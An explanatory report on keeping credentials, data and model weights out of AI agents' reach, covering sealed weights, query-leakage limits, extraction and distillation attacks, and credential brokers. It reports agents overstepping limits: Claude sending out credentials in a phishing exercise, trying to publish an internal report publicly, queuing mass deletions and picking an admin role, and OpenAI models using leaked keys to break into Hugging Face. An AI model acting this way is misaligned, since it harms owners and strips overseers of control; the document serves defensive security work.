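Closed models have begun to run on customers' premises. Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's services in customers' own data centres, offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro by August 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform supported confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. Buck reports in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that Google began previewing Gemini on Blackwell chips in Google Distributed Cloud in April 2026.

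Amazon's cloud company, AWS, followed in December 2026. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) covers the arrival of Anthropic's models on a service called AWS AI Factories. OpenAI's models are becoming available through the same service, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

The companies promote these services mainly as a way to protect customers' data. Buck describes how Gemini's prompts and fine-tuning data stay hidden from the infrastructure's operators, while Business Quarter presents the AWS service as an answer to restrictions on processing sensitive information elsewhere. Neither description shows that a customer couldn't copy the model. Cohere also emphasises data. Its Model Vault hides customers' prompts from Cohere and the cloud company, according to *Cohere's Model Vault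 now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so that outsiders can check it.

Nvidia has published a blueprint designed to protect both the model's developer and the customer. It uses the same kind of encrypted delivery and attested key release, so the developer keeps control of the weights without seeing the customer's prompts or answers.

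| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Closed models in customers' data centres | Offered by Google and AWS |
| GPUs that can decrypt weights inside a TEE | On sale from Nvidia |
| Blueprint for sealed models on customers' machines | Published by Nvidia |
| TEEs that resist physical attacks | Recommended by RAND for SL4 |
| Sealed devices that only answer queries and fine-tune | Recommended by RAND for SL5 |
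| Isolated areas for all work on weights, with limits on outgoing data | Draft standard, intended to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 |

### Where the seal could break

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key-release policy can effectively decrypt the model without attacking the TEE. A careless employee or a leaked access token could give an attacker that power. They recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when the TEE needs to decrypt the weights.

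Attackers may also target the machines that build the TEE's program. Malicious code added there would run inside the TEE, where the weights are unencrypted, and the resulting program would pass attestation if the developer approved it. Tools that developers download are another target. A 2016 security talk showed that one vendor delivered its tools for building SGX programs over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

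Unencrypted copies left over from training are a simpler target. A developer may seal the production model perfectly but forget a backup. RAND makes the general security point that strong protection for one copy doesn't compensate for weak protection of another.

The program inside the TEE can have faults of its own. It processes files and messages from an untrusted machine, and a mistake in handling them could let an attacker run code inside the TEE, where the weights are decrypted. Other people usually wrote much of the program's code, including the operating system and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other software. Developers can also leave a debugging mode available by mistake, which would let the host watch the program run.

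Even the encrypted file is worth stealing, because an attacker can store it until the key leaks or someone finds a way to break the encryption. Replacing the key afterwards wouldn't help, since the stolen copy would still open with the old one.

When a model is sealed on a customer's premises, the guards work for the party that isn't supposed to see the weights, a problem these precautions don't address. Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. The physical attacks described earlier cost very little compared with the value of a frontier model. Until chips can resist such attacks, the developer has to trust the customer not to try them.

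### When an agent does the research

Sealing the weights does not limit an agent that writes code or books flights, but it matters much more for an agent doing AI research, because that agent's job is to study and change models.

Under RAND's SL3 recommendations, researchers can query a model with text or fine-tune it through two specialised calls. One call runs the model forward from its input to its final layer. The other sends gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model, back from the final layer to the input. An agent could use the same calls to test a training method without reading the weights.

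The designer has to choose these calls carefully, because an agent could repeat a call that returns a single weight until it had them all. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply arbitrary loss functions (the scores that training tries to reduce), because they could design one that reveals the weights. A narrow interface is safer but rules out some experiments. Even if the interface returns only text, an agent can use that text to try to imitate the model.

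Debugging a model often requires looking inside it, as does interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers. RAND notes that popular software for both gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of the recommended interfaces. Researchers would have to adapt the software, work under a strict limit on outgoing data, or work in a room with an isolated network.

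Thiergart and colleagues put interpretability work inside the protected area, where every program must pass tests and be signed before it runs. AI models run their experiments outside. An agent that wanted to examine a model's internals would therefore have to submit its code and wait for approval, which would slow it down considerably because agents usually work by quick trial and error. This problem is likely to come up often, since the draft is meant mainly for a laboratory that has almost fully automated its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest one way around this: a powerful model inside the protected area could send out general plans for experiments, and less capable models would carry them out.

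The developer could instead let an agent work inside the protected area and read the weights there, like the agent that reads a folder of contracts inside a TEE. No one outside could read the weights, but only the restrictions on outgoing data would stop the agent from releasing them.

Those restrictions do much less to protect what an agent learns about building models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A research agent could therefore leak a valuable training technique in a few sentences, even if it had never read the weights.

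## How much does use alone reveal?

An agent that can't read a key, a model or a test set may still be able to work it out by making enough permitted calls, even if the seal is perfect. The number of calls it needs depends at least as much on what the capability computes as on how well it is sealed. In published attacks, working out a bank customer's PIN took about 15 yes-or-no answers, and working out a simple commercial model took 650 queries. But no feasible number of signatures reveals a well-designed signing key.

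### Counting the answers

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. An answer of *b* bits can take at most 2^*b* forms, so *q* answers can form at most 2^(*qb*) different sequences. Someone who sees only the answers can distinguish at most that many possible secrets, so the answers reveal at most *q* × *b* bits in total.

Suppose the box holds a random 256-bit key and returns only yes or no. No strategy can guarantee finding the key in fewer than 256 answers. An agent could guess sooner, but *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves that answers totalling *k* bits can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2^*k*. Without any answers, that chance is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so after 100 answers it is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁶, which is still negligible.

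After 256 answers, the bound no longer rules out recovering the whole key, so the key's safety depends on which questions the box accepts. If it accepts "Is the key larger than *x*?", each answer can halve the remaining range, and 256 answers are enough to find the key. At one answer per second, that takes just over four minutes. If it accepts only "Is the key exactly *x*?", each "no" rules out a single value, so the holder needs about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average.

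Capping the total at 128 answers would keep the key safe whatever the questions were, but a busy agent might use those up in its first minutes of legitimate work. Restricting the questions is therefore usually more practical than limiting their number. A cap also has to account for everything else the holder can observe. Error messages reveal information beyond the yes-or-no answers, and response times can too, as in the hardware side channels that affect TEEs.

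### Why a signing key survives endless use

A common kind of digital signature is 512 bits long and its private key 256 bits, so under the counting bound one signature could reveal the whole key. The public key, which anyone may have, already corresponds to exactly one private key. The private key stays secret because nobody knows a feasible way to calculate it.

Cryptographers therefore use a standard that Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest set out in 1988. An attacker who can get valid signatures on any messages they choose, as many as they like, must still be unable to forge a signature on a new one. A scheme whose signatures leaked the key in a usable form would fail, because an attacker with the key could sign anything.

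The Schnorr signature from the discussion of threshold signing, *s* = *k* + *ex*, shows how a scheme can meet the standard. Every signature gives the attacker one more equation but also one more unknown, because the signer picks a new random *k* each time. The signature also includes a public value derived from *k*, from which nobody can feasibly recover *k*. Anyone can choose *s* and *e* at random and calculate a matching public value without knowing *x*. These values look just like those in genuine signatures, except that *e* doesn't correspond to a real message. Genuine signatures therefore give an attacker no help in finding *x* that the attacker couldn't have produced alone, provided the function that computes *e* behaves like a random function.

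All of this depends on using a fresh *k* for each message. If a signer uses the same *k* for two messages, the signatures give two equations with two unknowns, which anyone can solve. In 2010, a group of hackers showed that Sony had made this mistake with a related scheme when it signed software for the PlayStation 3. They could calculate Sony's private key from published signatures alone.

### Functions that no seal can protect

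A function is learnable if someone who sees only its outputs can feasibly write a program that does the same thing. A pricing service that computes 3*x* + 7 is learnable because the answers for *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 reveal both numbers, even if the service's code is hidden in the best hardware available. A password check is very hard to learn because it returns yes for one secret input and no for everything else. If the password is long and random, a user who doesn't know it sees only refusals.

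This distinction is central to the theory of program obfuscation, the study of whether a program can be scrambled so that people can run it but not understand it. Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined the ideal in 2001. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) describes it informally as a guarantee that people with the scrambled program can do only what they could have done with black-box access to the original, which means submitting inputs and seeing outputs. An obfuscator that achieved this would provide use-only access in software alone, with no broker or special chip.

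Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than black-box access does. Their argument uses two programs that share two secrets, α and β. Program *C* returns β when it receives α, and zero otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can give *C* to *D* and get a 1. Someone with only black-box access has no code to give to *D*, can't write a substitute without knowing the secrets, and can't even tell *C* from a program that always returns zero.

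The argument works only because *C* is hard to learn, as *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) explains. If black-box access were enough to reconstruct *C*, having its code would reveal nothing extra. The result also does not rule out obfuscating particular programs. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) describes it as showing that at least one family of efficient programs can't meet the definition.

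Later work addressed programs closer to those people use. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) starts from a weaker kind of scrambling, which only has to make the scrambled versions of two programs indistinguishable when the programs have the same length and behaviour. If that is possible for all programs, then the ideal kind is impossible for all families of encryption algorithms and many signature schemes, at least when the attacker may have some additional information. An owner who wants an agent to sign messages without holding the key therefore can't rely on giving it a scrambled signing program, and needs the signing to happen somewhere the agent can't inspect, such as a broker or a security module.

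### Security modules that gave up their secrets

Hardware security modules can leak secrets even when nobody opens the case, if their commands return too much information. Banks use these modules to check PINs. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, and finding it should take 5,000 guesses on average if the module only confirms or rejects each one. In 2003, Mike Bond and Piotr Zieliński found that the modules let the calling program choose one of the settings used in the check. A dishonest insider could therefore find a PIN with only 15 answers on average, which is very close to the minimum, since each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. They estimated that an insider could discover about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with 24 by ordinary guessing.

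The repair is to make the setting permanent inside the module, or to have the module accept only values that the bank has authenticated. Either change takes some flexibility away from banks that use unusual settings. Limiting wrong guesses for each card would also help, but it would lock out customers who have forgotten their PINs.

In 2012, Romain Bardou and colleagues reported that security tokens, smartcards and the Estonian electronic identity card could reveal secret keys sent to them in encrypted form. The devices returned a distinctive error when the decrypted data had the wrong format, and each error disclosed a little about the contents. The new method cut the average number of queries needed for a 1,024-bit RSA key from 215,000 to 49,000, and to only 9,400 on some devices, which a computer can send without any person noticing.

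The usual countermeasure is to return the same refusal whatever went wrong. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend this for the wallet that holds their agents' private keys, along with limits on how often an agent can make requests. They also suggest that the wallet send proofs of identity straight to the service, so the agent learns only whether each one passed. But people need detailed error messages to fix mistakes. A uniform refusal would have left Kenney and colleagues guessing when their vault put a key in the wrong part of a request. An owner can keep the detailed reason in a log that the agent can't read, though an agent working unattended would still be stuck.

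Some interfaces can reveal a secret after very few queries. In 2010, Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues tested 17 commercial security tokens and extracted protected keys from nine of them by combining commands that the tokens were designed to accept. The other eight had severely restricted functions. The researchers also published a secure configuration that restricts fewer functions, but their results show how easily a useful set of commands can expose a key, even when each command looks harmless alone.

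### Copying a model from its answers

Simple machine-learning models can be learned from use as easily as the pricing formula. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services. Amazon's used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so it has only slightly more unknowns than inputs. The services also returned a precise confidence score with each prediction. Copying two Amazon models took 650 and 1,485 queries, and copying two BigML decision trees took 1,150 and 4,013.

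To make a model harder to copy, a service can return rounded confidence scores or only the predicted category. Tramèr and colleagues found that leaving out the scores made copying slower but didn't prevent it. Honest customers also need the scores. For example, a bank that uses a model to detect fraud may want them so that a person can review the uncertain cases.

Large language models have far too many parameters to copy in this way, but researchers have extracted parts of them. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. This layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run it, but it reveals the model's internal width, which OpenAI had kept secret.

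The attack relied on detailed scores for possible next words, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The published defences include adding random noise to the scores and refusing requests that both adjust and read them. The noise makes the scores less accurate for developers who use them to measure a model's uncertainty, and the refusals force developers who both adjusted and read scores in the same request to find another method.

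### Imitation through ordinary text

A rival can benefit from a model without seeing its scores or exact weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also train a model on the text they sell to customers.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused these three companies and three others of extracting billions of tokens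 from American models.

The counting bound limits 16 million replies to about 17 gigabytes of information, if the average reply had 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000. That is far too little to specify a one-terabyte model exactly. But an imitator already has a model and only wants to improve it at particular tasks, such as coding, so the bound is almost no protection against a useful imitation.

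It is less clear how much the imitators gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the number of exchanges is a crude measure, and that training on another model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse. The companies and agencies reporting these campaigns also have reasons to stress the danger. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Still, the speed and scale of MiniMax's effort suggest that its staff found the data valuable.

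Rate limits are a weak defence. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 each, and a programmer's agent could make that many in a few days. A limit low enough to stop the imitators would make the service useless for many of its best customers. Anthropic instead looks for coordinated patterns across accounts. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, startups and security researchers, so honest applicants in those groups face more scrutiny.

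### Sealed reasoning

Developers have concentrated on protecting the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This reasoning is especially useful for training other models. Anthropic compared student models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with others trained on summaries of it. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). Hiding the full reasoning therefore removes a substantial benefit, but a student trained on summaries can still do well.

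Anthropic's interface returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted block, which customers can't read but send back with their next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the earlier conversation and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort that began in early July 2026 against OpenAI's models and didn't break any encryption either.

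Anthropic's newest models now accept a reasoning block only with the same messages, tools and instructions that produced it, and only from the account that created it or a linked one. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract reasoning. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early evidence that the new measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. OpenAI made comparable changes. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that extraction attempts in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both results are encouraging, but they measure how well the defenses work against known methods, and attackers have already changed methods several times.

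These defences burden honest developers. Many agents shorten or rewrite old messages to save space, and their developers have to change that software. They can drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model may then produce many more tokens. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but a company making a million requests a day could still lose hundreds, and since 24 September it has had to pay for such blocked requests. Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic from imitators.

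O'Shei raises a more serious objection, that the first sign of an agent going wrong often appears in its reasoning. People who can't read that reasoning may notice the problem only after the agent has done something destructive. Summaries help, but someone investigating a failure may need the exact text. A developer that hides its model's reasoning from imitators also makes the model harder for customers to supervise.

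The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected imitators to make the stolen data less useful. This could harm honest users more than an open refusal would, because someone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes a similar complaint about a different safeguard, which silently weakened Claude's help with some AI research. When Anthropic suspected distillation, it switched to a weaker model and told the user.

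### Scoring against a hidden test

An agent that builds models may be able to score them on a test set it can't read. The score is supposed to show how well a model will do on new data, but every score also reveals something about the hidden examples. If the agent keeps whatever changes raise the score, it gradually fits its model to those examples, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with random data. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. The analyst checked each attribute against the hidden set, kept those that seemed to match the labels in both sets, and combined the best 500. The resulting model scored over 63% on the hidden set. The 10,000 checks hadn't revealed any individual label,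 but together they had revealed enough about the hidden set that the score no longer measured the model's true accuracy.

The researchers' remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the hidden set. For each query, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

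This works because agreement reveals very little. In a related method that returns only pass or fail, 1,000 answers could in principle reveal 1,000 bits. But if the system stops after three failures, only about 167 million sequences of answers are possible, or about 27 bits. An analyst whose ideas mostly pass can therefore safely ask many questions.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the hidden set. In another test, 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, and the analyst still found a good model. These experiments show that the method can work in practice, but they used less noise and a smaller threshold than the proof requires, so the proof's full guarantee doesn't apply to them.

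Honest analysts get less precise scores. With the threshold in these experiments, a reported accuracy could be wrong by up to four percentage points, more than the difference between many competing models. A larger hidden set allows more precision, but according to the proof, a budget a hundred times larger requires roughly ten times as many examples. An analyst who has used up the budget must wait for someone to collect new data, even if they made every query in good faith.

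## Which attacks does the separation stop?

An agent can't disclose what it can't reach. This is the main argument for keeping keys, data and weights away from agents, and it has three steps:

1. To disclose a secret, an agent needs a copy of it, or of something equally useful, in its context or its sandbox.
2. The design keeps every such copy out of both.
3. The agent therefore can't disclose the secret, whatever anyone tells it and whatever it is trying to do.

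If the argument holds, the separation stops four attacks. Suppose someone hijacks the documentation agent while its sandbox contains a GitHub token. The attacker can steal the token, use it from another machine, keep using it after the agent has finished, and pass it to other people. If a broker holds the token instead, the attacker can only make requests through the agent, and only while it is running.

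The argument does not depend on how the model behaves. But step 2 holds only if the agent cannot reach another copy of the secret, no answer contains the secret, the trusted components work correctly, and the handle that the agent gets in place of the secret is useless outside its session.

### The February 2026 exercise

The phishing exercise at Anthropic shows why it helps to assume nothing about the model. An employee pasted a researcher's prompt into Claude Code, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude read a file of cloud credentials and sent out the contents. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general.

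Developers train models to trust their user more than a web page or an email, and classifiers are meant to flag actions that the user didn't ask for. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks commands on the user's behalf, catches about 83% of overeager actions. In the exercise, training and classifiers had little to detect because the user had entered the request and the actions matched it. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

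Developers could make models more suspicious of any request that involves credentials, but the models would then leave more genuine requests undone. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models login details for fictional services and showed them both genuine and phishing pages. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, the agents gave account information to phishing pages in 19.9% to 76.7% of runs, depending on the model. Agents were more careful when they were only sorting an inbox. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate was 31.2% when it was asked to log in and 1.8% when it was sorting an inbox, but the share of genuine requests it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

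Putting the credentials file out of reach would have worked in all 25 runs, even with Claude no more suspicious than it was. Blocking the outgoing request would have worked only if the filter recognised the destination as bad. The attacker in the Claude Cowork case got past such a filter by uploading files to Anthropic's own address.

The same barrier works against an honest mistake, when there is no attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords.

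A broker would probably have protected passwords from the phishing pages too, although Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this. The pages all had a flaw in their address or connection, such as a misspelled domain or no encryption, so a broker that inserts a password only for the right host name, over a properly encrypted connection, would withhold it from all of them. The models were much less consistent. When the host name was right but the connection was unencrypted, Opus 4.8 logged in 90.6% of the time after a user asked it to.

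None of this protects the employee. The researcher could have asked for the credentials file directly, and the employee might have sent it.

### Each design against each adversary

The table shows whether an adversary can obtain the key, data or weights that a design protects. It does not cover the harm an agent can do with permitted requests. "Stopped" means that the attack fails if all four conditions hold.

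| Design | Planted instructions | Misbehaving model | Careless or deceived user | Machine's operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Stopped: the agent has no key to send | Stopped: the model's motive makes no difference | Reduced: the user may have another copy of the key | Untouched: the operator can read the broker's memory |
| Object capability | Reduced: the agent can leak only what its references let it read | Reduced: the model can't name anything else | Reduced: the user can expose only what they let the agent reach | Untouched: the operator controls the runtime |
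| Opaque reference | Reduced: the planner never reads them, but they can supply a false address | Reduced: the planner can't read the data but may send it to the wrong place | Untouched: the design trusts the user's request | Untouched: the interpreter holds the data unencrypted |
| TEE | Untouched: a model inside may still obey them | Untouched: code inside can read everything | Untouched: the TEE carries out an authorised user's requests | Reduced: the hardware encrypts memory, but researchers have broken several TEEs |
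| Homomorphic encryption or MPC | Stopped: the agent has only ciphertext or a single share | Stopped: the model can't decrypt the data either | Reduced: a user with the key can decrypt the data and reveal it | Stopped, unless MPC operators pool their shares |
| Sealed weights | Stopped: no permitted call returns the weights | Reduced: a research agent may work where it can read them | Reduced: users can't copy the weights but can imitate the model | Reduced: someone who can open the server may still extract them |

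Some of these marks are close calls. The mark for a misbehaving model is "reduced" because some agents do AI research. "Stopped" would be fair for most agents, since a model that writes code or books flights has no more access to sealed weights than anyone else.

No practical design stops every attack in the table. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation come closest, but they are too slow for most of what agents do. Running a broker inside a trusted execution environment is more practical.

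The table also leaves out malicious software on the agent's machine, which is a common way to lose keys. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which altered versions of Nx, a programming tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code also used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

Ganesan proposes a design against both this software and planted instructions. On a laptop, a security chip generates a separate key for each agent and service, and the key never leaves the chip. A separate program asks the chip for signatures and refuses requests from programs it didn't start. This check is the weak point, because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request, and someone with administrator rights can defeat the check. In the cloud, a key service releases keys only to a sandbox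 whose attestation matches the expected software, so an attacker who has altered the sandbox's software gets no keys. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so there are no measurements.

### Is there another copy within reach?

A broker protects only the copy of a key that it holds. Developers have often used the key for months before they install a broker, and they may have left other copies in a settings file, a script or a backup. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 keys, including a GitHub token and Amazon cloud credentials. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read. Maiti's remedy is to move the keys into a separate container that adds them to outgoing requests, but any keys left in an old start-up file would still be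 exposed.

Automatic backups may also copy files like these to cloud storage, where the provider, and possibly other users, can read them (Trail of Bits, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025).

The best evidence on how many copies a machine holds comes from Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that stole secrets from software developers and published them in late 2025. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses data from 6,943 affected machines, most of them automated build machines rather than personal computers. GitGuardian found that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5% held over 100. Together, the machines held 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, so each secret appeared about nine times on average. An owner who moves one copy of a key to a broker may therefore have several more to find.

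GitGuardian also counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. MCP configuration files exposed 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 still worked, partly because popular set-up guides often recommend putting keys directly in those files.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and large totals can make a problem look more common than it is. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers and found insecurely stored secrets in 0.69% of them, or 0.26% after correcting for false alarms. But developers write that code for publication, so they have reason to remove secrets first. The files an agent works with at a company are more like private code, and GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. For an agent that reads a company's own code, the condition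 that the files contain no secrets will often fail.

Credentials can also leak through add-ons called skills, which many agents use. Skills are packages of written instructions and code that anyone can publish. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520 of them, or 3.1%, leaked credentials. Of these, 437 leaked because the developer had been careless, and the other 83 were malicious. The risk from one skill is small, but it grows with each skill a user installs.

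Most tools for agents still depend on keys that someone has to store. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 29% of 7,973 servers running on the internet relied on them and another 30% used OAuth. OAuth tokens usually expire sooner, but they are normally bearer tokens too.

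An agent may also be able to reach credentials that belong to strangers. OpenAI's reports of misaligned behaviour include models that used leaked keys (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents that found other people's credentials on the public internet in July 2026 and used some of them to break into Hugging Face. A broker can't stop an agent from using such keys, because it never held them. Only limits on what the agent can contact would help.

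Such an agent could find many exposed keys. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, scanned about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. They call this a lower bound because they checked only those services. The keys included 119 GitHub tokens, which together gave access to 4,270 private repositories.

### Can an answer contain the secret?

Brokers search replies for the secret because a service may send it back in an error message. Chen and colleagues found a more ordinary leak, in which programmers print a value to the screen to check that their code works, then forget to remove the command. This usually does little harm on a programmer's own computer. But an agent's software adds whatever a tool prints to the model's context, where an attacker can use planted instructions to ask for a printed key. Such leftover print commands accounted for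 73.5% of the problems in the carelessly written skills.

A broker prevents this leak if the skill never receives the real key, because the skill can then print only a placeholder. The protection is lost if the owner gives a skill the real key because it needs it, for example to sign something.

A secret in the model's context may also leak even if the agent behaves perfectly. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos put decoy links and cloud credentials in about two million prompts to popular AI services. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders later opened the links and used the credentials. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at AI providers, and of companies in AI marketplaces reading customers' prompts without authorisation.

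### Do the trusted parts work?

Jin and colleagues promise secrecy for CapSeal only if its whole trusted computing base works correctly and no attacker has administrator rights. These are reasonable assumptions for a well-maintained machine, but if either fails, an attacker may get every key at once.

Services that store keys for many customers are an obvious target. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports a break-in at one such service that may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its users, regardless of how their agents behaved.

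A broker works well against an agent that bypasses it, because the keys stay with the broker. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls, therefore recommends keeping the secrets only on the gateway as the strongest protection against bypasses. It ranks this above blocking every other network route or scanning the configuration for tools that avoid the gateway.

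### Is the handle worthless elsewhere?

A hijacked agent can always leak the handle it uses in place of the key. A leaked CapSeal handle is useless to an attacker because it works only in its own session. Commercial products give the agent a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key only in traffic from the owner's sandbox, so a placeholder sent from anywhere else is an invalid key.

If a proxy accepts a session token from any machine, the token is another bearer credential, and a thief can use the agent's access until it expires. Ganesan's design ties each token to a key in the security chip, so a copied token doesn't work without that chip. Each signature also covers the service's address, a one-time challenge and a counter that must rise each time. If the counter fails to rise, the service treats the key as cloned and cancels it.

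### Recovering from a leak

Separation also makes it easier to recover when something goes wrong. CapSeal can cancel a handle immediately, which ends the agent's access. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the agent's virtual machine a limited token for each session. Revoking that token leaves the user's credentials working.

A leaked key takes far more work to fix. The owner has to notice the leak, cancel the key with the service that issued it, and replace it in every program that used it. Many owners never finish. GitGuardian retested keys that had been valid in 2022 and found that about 64% still worked in January 2026. It attributes this to fear of outages, since cancelling a key breaks any program that still uses it.

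Demir and colleagues emailed organisations whose keys were visible on websites and checked the results every day for two weeks. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The number of visible keys fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had removed the key from the page without cancelling it, so anyone with a saved copy of the page could still use it. Nearly six months after the first emails, 660 of the keys still worked.

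Deleting a key from public code has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found that secrets that developers had removed from their skills remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

Even companies with good security staff can struggle to work out which credentials an attacker has. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began cancelling affected credentials on 19 July in the July 2026 incident. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel the affected credentials it had found there. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same attack.

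A broker also makes keys easier to replace, because the owner can change the stored key once instead of in every agent. If an intruder has broken into the broker itself, the owner has to replace every key the broker held, because cancelling handles isn't enough. The broker's records at least show which keys those are.

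## Which attacks remain when the agent can still act?

A broker that keeps the GitHub token from the documentation agent still files the issues the agent requests. Someone who hijacks the agent can't take the token, but can have the broker use it for anything the token's scope allows. If the token permitted deletion, the attacker could have a repository deleted. An agent that can make payments might pay a false invoice, and one that can send email might forward private files to a stranger, without either seeing a password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised.

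Agents also do such things when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases from inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

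Auto mode's classifier blocked all three. A broker would have supplied the right key for each request unless its rules happened to exclude that request. This is why Kenney and colleagues barely lowered their rating for over-privileged connections after hiding the keys.

### How far narrow scopes help

Owners can avoid much of this harm by granting less access, which works well when they know the task in advance. GitHub's design lets the documentation agent create one issue per run by default, so a hijacked run can produce at most one bad issue. Claude Cowork can open a folder as read-only, writable without permission to delete, or fully writable. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

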